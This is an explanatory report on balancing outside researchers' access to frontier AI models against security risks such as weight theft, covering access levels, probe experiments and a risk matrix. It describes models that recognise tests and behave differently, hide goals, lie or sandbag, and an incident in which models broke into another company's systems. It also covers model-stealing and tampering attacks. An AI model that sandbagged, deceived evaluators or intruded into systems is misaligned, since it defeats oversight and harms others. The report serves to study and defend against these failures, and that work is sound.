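# Balancing independent researcher access to AI models against security risk

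## What access to an AI model means and why it is disputed

Independent access to AI models means letting outsiders examine a model, or its developer's records about it, to check the developer's claims about the model's safety. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models hold nearly everything outsiders would need for this, and they keep much of it secret, some of it for good reason. Sharing it with more people also creates more ways for thieves to steal it or careless insiders to leak it.

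An outside team may struggle to check a developer's claim that its model does not deceive users, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and its answers then tell the team little about how it behaves elsewhere. In early 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published its own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and claimed in a separate risk report that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from the company. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and gave that claim a verdict of "Uncertain", according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, because staged temptations reveal less about a model that can recognise them as staged. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* recounts that Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting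 AI deception, had the same problem with its own tests of Opus 4.6 and got no meaningful result.

### What there is to see

The team can always start with outputs, the text a model returns, but these are inherently limited as evidence of deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two research models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which model is lying. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

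Despite that result, activations are not a reliable lie detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that an earlier kind of probe did poorly across varied sets of deceptive text, since deception takes many forms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that every tool that read or altered a model's internals was less useful for uncovering hidden behaviours than the best prompting tool. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and each taught not to confess, and had an AI agent try to identify the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best prompting tool, which gave the model raw text to continue, using openings written by a second model. One of the internals tools, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

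The investigator agent accounts for part of that gap. Sheshadri and colleagues note that tools that found good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, which ignored them or could not separate useful evidence from noise. The most effective tool also bypassed the chat format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. So even the method that does not require access to the model's internals may need the developer's cooperation.

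Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can show this text to evaluators or withhold it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they deleted passages in which o3 speculated that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers needed to be able to edit the reasoning as well as read it. But written reasoning does not include everything. When Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found unwritten signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning.

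Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A deceptive reply that would appear once in ten thousand tries is hard to find by prompting the model repeatedly, but if the team knows which reply to look for, it can use log-probabilities to get that reply's probability directly.

All of this depends on the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A team that can work with the weights can compute any activation, as well as the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if one of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether a behaviour that safety training suppressed comes back.

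The finished model may be the wrong thing to test, though. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that signs of scheming can grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to conceal such reasoning or word it innocently. During one stretch of training, the rate at which o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing.

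Safety filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. An evaluator who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it unless the developer switches the filter off. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers may disclose very little of this material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI simply attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A team with the full results could look for tests that the developer ran but left out of its published account.

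### Three depths of access

Evaluators and developers sort technical access into three depths, with names borrowed from software testing.

| Depth | What the outside team can do | What it could try on the deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, nothing more | Stage situations that tempt the model to lie |
| Grey-box | The same, plus a limited view of internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations | Measure how probable a false answer was, or run a probe |
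| White-box | Use the model with full technical access, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Damp the internal signs of test recognition and repeat the test, or fine-tune to bring out hidden behaviour |

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Charnock and colleagues classify access to written reasoning and checkpoints as black-box, because the evaluator still only sends and reads text, and they classify some fine-tuning as grey-box. Casper and colleagues allow no fine-tuning under grey-box access. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement for "grey-box access" with different understandings of whether the team may retrain the model.

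How deeply evaluators can examine a model is also separate from whether they can copy it. Casper and colleagues compared the techniques that each kind of access permits. They found that an evaluator using a suitable interface, with the weights still on the developer's machines, can do everything that full white-box access allows except copy the weights. They classed this as a very light grey form of access. Counting it as white-box access without copying is more useful, because the team can see just as much when checking the deception claim.

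### Who is asking

Most outside evaluators of frontier models work at the developer's invitation, often with its funding. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give some of them access comparable to an employee's, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of the promise. Auditors have the narrower job of checking a developer against a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify the developer's safety claims too, using confidential information.

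Academics often have no contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that they test whatever the public can buy, and risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats if they probe too hard. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. The European Union's AI Office can demand access by law, and developers are wary of it because it is a regulator.

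Security defenders want to use a strong model to help find holes in their own software, which is the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They have no need to examine the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, separates three of these groups (governments, independent evaluators and defenders) and observes that national-security arguments repeatedly conflate them. This confusion has practical effects, as when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to two of its models by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff. An order in those terms, prompted by fear of what adversaries might do with a model, shuts out foreign evaluators as well as foreign hackers.

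The risks also differ. Each defender who gets a model can use its abilities against someone else's software. An evaluator with deep access may never use those abilities on a real system, but sees more of how the model works.

### What each side stands to lose

Developers largely control the checks on their own products. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), this control covers what evaluators assess, who they are, who pays them, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. Earlier research on audits, summarised in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), found that many assessments billed as external were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and sometimes could veto unfavourable findings. Even if the developer acts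 in good faith and applies no pressure, an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. If the outside team examining the deception claim works under such terms and finds nothing, readers cannot know how much weight to give that result.

Developers' first argument for limiting access is that they can cancel a password or repair a filter but cannot recall copied weights. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune away the safety training and run the result indefinitely. Attackers might be able to steal weights even if every evaluator is honest. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, warn that remote evaluation often exposes credentials over the internet, and that an intruder who obtained them could potentially take weights, remove safety controls or plant backdoors. Less serious leaks also matter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*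 (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The benefits of researcher access are hard to separate from the security risks because the same information can serve both research and misuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, leaving aside limits on resources, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

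"Security" can cover several different worries. The theft of weights is irreversible. The loss of a trade secret costs the developer money and may help a rival. A third worry is embarrassment, which Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept because the point of an assessment is to find improprieties. They do grant that the legal exposure is real, and cite a federal court that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that refuses an outside team access should be able to name which of these harms it fears. If it fears theft of the weights, it has to explain why an interface that keeps them on its own machines would not be enough. There may be a good explanation, since interfaces leak and attackers steal credentials.

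A similar dispute arose over independent car repair. Garages outside the manufacturers' networks needed the manufacturers' data in order to diagnose and fix modern cars. Manufacturers answered that sharing it was unsafe, because somebody could use the same access to steal a car or tamper with it. They also earned money from repairs, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the objection was sincere. The comparison is imperfect because a thief can make unlimited copies of stolen model weights but not of a stolen car. But the car dispute is older, so courts, lawmakers and neutral bodies have had time to test the manufacturers' objections.

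### What an access request has to settle

Before it can start, the team with the deception claim needs to know how much of the model it can see, what safeguards will apply and what it may publish. It also needs to know whether it is the right team, and whether the developer, a government or some neutral body decides that.

In May 2026, RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reported from a meeting of around 40 specialists that the field had no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to fill that gap.

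The answers also depend on one another. A team with white-box access but no right to publish can inform only the developer, while one that may publish anything but sees only outputs can report little about a model that recognises tests. The dispute over publication became public in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

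## Choosing how much access an evaluation needs

A developer and an outside team can avoid much argument about depth of access by first writing down the claim the team will check, asking what evidence would show it to be false, and then arranging the least access that would produce that evidence. To refute a claim that a model scores loan applicants from two groups alike, the team needs only enough of the model's scores, not its weights. But outputs may never refute a claim that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides a goal will produce innocent outputs.

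The second step takes the most care. A test that finds nothing supports a claim only if it would probably have found something had the claim been false.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the useful depth of access varies from claim to claim. They trained probes to do an auditor's job, varying each probe's depth of access to the model, number of training queries and size.

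The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests on small classifiers, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access added little because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs.

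The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries were used. It did better when given the raw scores behind the predictions, and better still when given activations. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but faking the activations that led to it is much harder.

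The third task was to spot lies by four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer, they averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. These results support giving a lie-detection team some activations, but the team has little reason to ask for all of them.

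They also show why it is important to state the claim narrowly. The probes with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of those other kinds, deeper access made the probes slightly worse, possibly because they had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer claims that its model almost never gives a certain harmful answer, and the team runs n independent queries without getting that answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so that rate is about 3/n.

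After 3,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the public uses the model 10 million times, that rate means 10,000 failures, which may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies but not if they give usable help with a weapon. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the team would need three million queries without a failure. A developer can allow that many queries without revealing any of the model's internals, so sometimes the only extra access a team should ask for is a higher query allowance.

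Log-probabilities let a team calculate how likely a model is to give a particular reply without sampling it repeatedly. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply, and adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of that probability. If the natural logarithms for a particular harmful reply add up to −13.8, the model will give that reply about once in a million tries. The team can calculate this in a single pass, whereas sampling would take about a million queries on average to produce the reply once.

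The shortcut works only for a reply whose exact wording the tester can specify. The same harmful advice can be worded in countless ways, so adding up the probabilities of the wordings a tester thinks of gives only a lower bound on the total. The result also applies only to one prompt. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to repeat the calculation over many samples of the reasoning.

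Neither method helps if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Even 3,000 queries without a failure then put an upper bound only on the failure rate in tests and give little information about the failure rate in use. Log-probabilities have the same limitation. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n calculation assumes that the queries are independent and resemble real use.

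### Access, information and time

A team needs information and time as well as access to the model itself. In their January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues distinguish what the team can do with the model, what the developer tells the team about it, and how long the team has. They combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

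| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; written reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the team's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and the raw scores behind log-probabilities; fine-tuning towards an objective the team defines; direct access to the filters |
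| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included topics with both harmful and harmless uses; the intended behaviour; areas that fine-tuning and safety training covered | Nothing further | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools, data and sampling | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
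| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results, including any conflicting ones | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | A list of measures; the design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
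| Proposed match in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses low systemic risk, and AL2 for a significantly more capable release. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's results, or one whose developer can protect its secrets with tools such as secure enclaves.

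The levels do not fully match their short descriptions. AL1 is described as providing "minimal" information, yet it includes details of the safety filters, which the paper's own scale ranks as "substantial". The paper also lists activations as a form of grey-box access, but AL2 omits them. Only AL3 includes them, along with gradients, full test reports and a longer timetable. A team that wanted one layer of activations for a lie detector would therefore have to request far more than it could use, or ask for a combination that matches none of the levels. Charnock and colleagues allow such combinations, describing their taxonomy as a menu and saying that a developer need not offer the same level on every dimension.

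In practice, evaluators had been given much less time than any of the three levels provides. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release (elsewhere in the paper, they say one week). Twenty business days is about four calendar weeks. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run their existing tests and find obvious faults, but they don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Extra documents are also less useful to them because they have little time to read them.

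Deeper access can partly make up for having less time, since log-probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples. But some faults, such as hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, remain very hard to find from outputs, even for a team with the full training data.

The last row of the table is the paper's own interpretation of the EU code of practice. According to the European Commission, the relevant chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to the code's standards mostly by looking at what developers had already done. They classed black-box access before release as best practice because it was common, and custom fine-tuning and access to log-probabilities as state of the art because some developers had offered them. They put white-box access to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights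 private) in the top category because no outside evaluator had tried it yet.

This method bases the standard on how much access companies give, and those same companies have to meet it. If they all give little, the state of the art stays low, but a single generous agreement could raise it. Anthropic's decision in the autumn of 2026 to give a METR team employee-like access may already have made the January classification out of date. Charnock and colleagues expected to revise their levels as practice changed.

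### From minimal access to the white-box argument

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses the term "minimal sufficient access" for the principle of granting the least access that will do the job. To find out what was sufficient, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. They sorted the forms of access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and obtaining background information and related models.

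Bucknall and Trager found that needs varied greatly by research area. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its behaviour, often required inspecting and changing the model's internals. Most evaluations at the time tested behaviour, so sampling from the model was often enough, preferably after some fine-tuning. The researchers they interviewed doubted that this would last. They recommended research interfaces that would let sufficiently trusted outsiders fine-tune a model, see its raw output scores and keep working on the same version after the developer released a newer one.

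By 2024 the debate had shifted from what researchers were using to the limits of black-box testing. Casper and colleagues pointed out that black-box tests can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but offer little evidence that no such input exists. They gave the example of checking whether a model flatters its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs has to collect conversations and look for flattery, while one who can see the model's activations can test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't base flattery on it.

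The paper also argued that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by developing them with full access to an open model and then transferring them. This partly weakens the case for deeper access, because it means outsiders can sometimes find faults in a closed model without it. The paper also conceded that interpretability methods were imperfect and that no one had thoroughly analyzed a large model.

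In May 2026 Apollo Research gave a more specific reason for white-box access: models recognise tests. Developers' own reports on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all recorded the models writing that they might be in a test. Evaluators can read such remarks, but they get no warning when a model recognises a test without saying so. In one Anthropic analysis, a tool that turns activations into readable text produced signs of test recognition 16% of the time, though the model had never mentioned being tested. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators should assume test recognition is always present and always affects black-box results.

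The 16% figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody can independently check whether the tool described the activations correctly. Interventions give better evidence. Some forms of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and when researchers deleted remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning. Test recognition therefore changed how these models behaved, and researchers could not have measured how much from outputs alone.

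Apollo Research, which has an interest in the outcome because it carries out evaluations of this kind, asked for at least unedited written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safety measures, and activations. It also asked for parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any access a developer's own staff relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Minimal sufficient access requires the evaluator to show a need, whereas parity puts the burden on the developer. That makes sense for claims about deception, because the developer knows which tools its own staff found necessary and the evaluator may not.

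### What deeper access found in experiments

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of a small open-weight model that had undergone training meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to recover that knowledge in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six altering the model's activations or weights.

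For each version, the researchers compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 versions. It also did at least as well on 60 when compared with a separate prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. One version scored 26% on a multiple-choice biology test, about what guessing would earn. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, so a team with black-box access would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

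Fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced most of the effect by teaching the biology again, because a single training step raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight removal methods.

If a developer claims that its model no longer has certain knowledge, recovering that knowledge through brief fine-tuning is strong evidence against the claim. If the developer claims only that customers cannot extract the knowledge through a chat window, the same result is a warning rather than a refutation, because those customers cannot fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve.

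*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people, as well as tools, could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three were honest but could have harmless quirks. A second team, who did not know which was which, had 160 person-hours to sort them by reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes on activations. The second team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy.

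The second team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. By training the models, the team caught the sandbagger it had wanted to deploy and cleared one honest model, but it also abandoned its correct verdict on the other sandbagger. The team didn't have time to train that model on the test where the model underperformed. Later analysis indicated that this training would have revealed the hidden ability, so in this case the team had too little time to make full use of its access.

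The team had access to activations from the start, so the scores of one out of five and two out of five do not compare black-box with white-box access. In the first round, the probes had correctly pointed to a sandbagger, but they had also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them. Training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With five models and one team, the scores are weak evidence of how often either approach would succeed elsewhere.

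Sheshadri and colleagues found that their best prompting tool beat every tool that used internals, and that the value of internals tools depended on the model. On the models that were easiest to audit, internals tools raised the AI investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. In one group of models, the investigator uncovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a tool that sorts activations into readable features, and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

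The results of an earlier auditing game seem more favourable to deep access. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an ordinary interface failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this result how much each helped.

Across these experiments, the evidence for deeper access is strongest for fine-tuning to check whether a model has really lost an ability. Access to activations helps when the team knows what it is looking for and has time to learn how reliable its tools are. In the largest comparison so far, well-designed prompting did at least as well as deeper access in open-ended searches for hidden behaviour.

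### From open models to closed ones

Most of these comparisons used open-weight models because measuring what each level of access adds requires having every level, along with models whose secrets are already known. Developers of closed models have not offered outsiders that combination. Until one does, evidence that might persuade developers to open their models will be hard to collect.

The numbers may well not apply to frontier models. The open models in these studies are far smaller, and those of Che and colleagues all derive from a single model with eight billion weights. Researchers also planted the hidden behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge gradually in training. Taylor and colleagues think the sandbagging they planted may instead have been harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident, partly because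 their models did not reason about it in writing. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

Results differ even among open models. In the lie-detection task, probes that read only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, which left much more room for deeper access to improve detection on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues caution that an access rule calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

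Open-model findings about what can happen are safer to apply to closed models than findings about how often it happens. If training can leave knowledge in a model that prompts cannot reach, a closed model's developer cannot rule this out with prompts alone. The little evidence from closed models supports this, since the interventions on o3, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview all changed behaviour that outputs alone had not explained. However, the developers carried out or took part in that work, and it does not show how often an outside team with the same access would catch a deceptive model. A developer who considers the open-model evidence irrelevant would need to explain how its own model differs, and could show this most easily by letting someone repeat the test.

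### What deeper access costs

Apart from the risk of theft, developers can reasonably object that deeper access takes staff time. Somebody has to build the interface, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, and the people who know how are usually busy. Longer evaluations can also delay a release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. They suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms, which would reduce negotiation, but staff would still have to supervise the evaluators.

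OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a policy similar to the procedure at the start of this section. By default, outside testers get models and information that OpenAI intends to make public or put into production, and they get deeper access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, some teams testing for cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safety measures, and several others could read the model's written reasoning. The policy's weakness is that OpenAI decides what an evaluation requires.

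An alternative is for the developer to run the experiment itself and have outsiders review it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release, to find out whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model into something dangerous. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. It argued that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the expensive experiment. Secrecy about the weights is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI was about to release them.

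This kind of review can find a badly designed experiment or a conclusion that the data do not support. It is much less likely to find a result that the developer left out, or a fault that only a different experiment would expose. It therefore suits disputes about the developer's reasoning rather than its data. To check a claim that a model hides nothing, the team needs to be able to run a test that the developer did not choose.

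A single evaluation often covers several claims, and they rarely need the same access:

| Claim | Evidence that could refute it | Least access likely to yield it |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats two groups alike on average | A difference between the groups' average outputs | Black-box, with a large query allowance |
| The model gives a specified harmful reply less than once in a million tries | A higher calculated probability on realistic prompts | Log-probabilities |
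| Safety training removed a hazardous ability | The ability returns after brief fine-tuning | Fine-tuning through the developer's interface |
| The model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test | Behaviour changes when the team suppresses signs of recognition | Written reasoning that the team can edit, and activations that it can read and alter |
| The developer's published test results are complete | Relevant tests missing from the published account | Full internal test reports |

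For the last claim, the team may not need to touch the model at all.

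## Estimating the security risk that access adds

Once a team has worked out the least access it needs, the developer has to judge how much risk that access would add. The developer already faces some risk, since its own staff work with the model every day and customers send it prompts. The relevant measure for an access request is therefore the marginal risk, which is the chance of a serious loss with the outside team minus the chance without it. Developers have published very little that would let anyone measure this, so estimates rest mostly on expert ratings and a small number of incidents.

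### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026 RUSI published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which sets out an Access–Risk Matrix. This table rates each combination of access type and security risk as high, medium or low.

Some of the risks concern the model itself. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which is training a second model on many of the first one's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built the model to build something similar. Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor, so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it afterwards. A jailbreak, by contrast, bypasses the model's safety training for one session without changing the model.

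Other risks come from how people handle access. Someone may expose sensitive material by accident, steal an evaluator's credentials, or keep using access that should have ended with the project. Hurel and colleagues call the last of these access persistence. They also include a column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do harm in the world, and treat it as a possible result of the other risks.

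The paper's text lists seven kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows because training data and evaluation data have separate rows. "Configuration" covers the model's settings and the developer's standing instructions to it. "Tools and connections" covers whatever lets the model run code or reach other systems. In the table below, H, M and L are the ratings, and a dash marks a combination the paper lists as not applicable.

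| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
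| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

A high rating means that the access is a main means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access helps meaningfully but is not the main means, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly or a little. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is. Theft by someone who can read the weights gets a high rating because reading the weights is how they would steal them, even if an evaluator is unlikely to try.

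The ratings also don't measure marginal risk. Plain querying has a high rating for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by sending it prompts. But any paying customer can send prompts, so an evaluator with an ordinary account adds almost nothing to that risk. An evaluator using a version with its safety filters switched off adds more, but the matrix puts both evaluators in the same row.

### What the matrix finds, and how far to trust it

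Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. It has four high ratings in the table, twice as many as any other row. They name plain querying and evaluation results as the least risky overall. They also find that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose increase the risk of every kind of access, so developers should control both in every evaluation. Even low-risk access can help an attacker prepare a more serious attack. For instance, evaluation results can reveal which of a model's safeguards are weak.

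The matrix does not support all of these claims. Querying and evaluation results each have one high rating and configuration has none, so the claim that the first two are the least risky must rest on something other than the ratings. The matrix marks persistence as not applicable to reading internals, although persistence supposedly worsens every case, and a forgotten account that can still read the weights would seem to be one of the worst. The matrix also has no rating for stolen credentials under tools and connections, even though another table in the same paper lists credential compromise as a risk of that access.

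Some of the rows are too broad to settle a particular request. "Reading internals" includes both activations and weights, so a team that sees one layer of activations through an interface is in the same row as a team that can download the model. The row is rated high for theft because someone could copy the weights directly, so the developer should not use that rating to refuse the first team.

The row for changing internals has a similar problem. Manipulation is dangerous because it affects everyone who uses the altered model. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer then deletes, can't harm later users that way. The risk exists if the evaluator can reach the version the developer will release, or if someone takes the altered copy.

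The same access label can also mean different things in different papers. Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3 but add limited access to activations to AL2. A developer that looked up the risks of AL2 in one paper and granted the access described in the other would be assessing different access from what it granted.

The ratings are expert judgements. For the paper, the project consulted 39 experts individually or in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They included evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. Each cell has a single rating that does not show how much the experts disagreed, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. That gives readers a reason to check the ratings for a bias towards caution, but the paper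 argues against blanket restrictions and for broader access with suitable controls.

The matrix is most useful as a checklist. A developer and an evaluator can check whether each entry in the row for the access in question applies to their arrangement. They still have to estimate how likely each loss is.

### Cases close to evaluators and cases far from them

Hurel and colleagues illustrate each risk with real events, which they say did not necessarily involve evaluators. Only one involved outsiders whom a developer had approved to study its model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its model LLaMA, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They class this as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend it, though whoever posted the files may well have done so deliberately.

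The LLaMA leak is strong evidence about the risk of giving researchers the model weights themselves, as Meta did, because a single dishonest or careless recipient was enough to release them. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from evaluators who work through an interface and never have a copy of the weights.

Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an interface can also leak part of a model. They recovered the entire final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries, and estimated that doing the same to the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it. Still, the developers had considered that layer secret, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the weakness.

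This attack needed only the kind of access that the companies were selling to the public. It is therefore much better evidence about the risk from the interfaces that developers build for evaluators than about the risk from evaluators themselves. A research interface that returns more numbers than the public one might leak more, and its designers would have to test for that.

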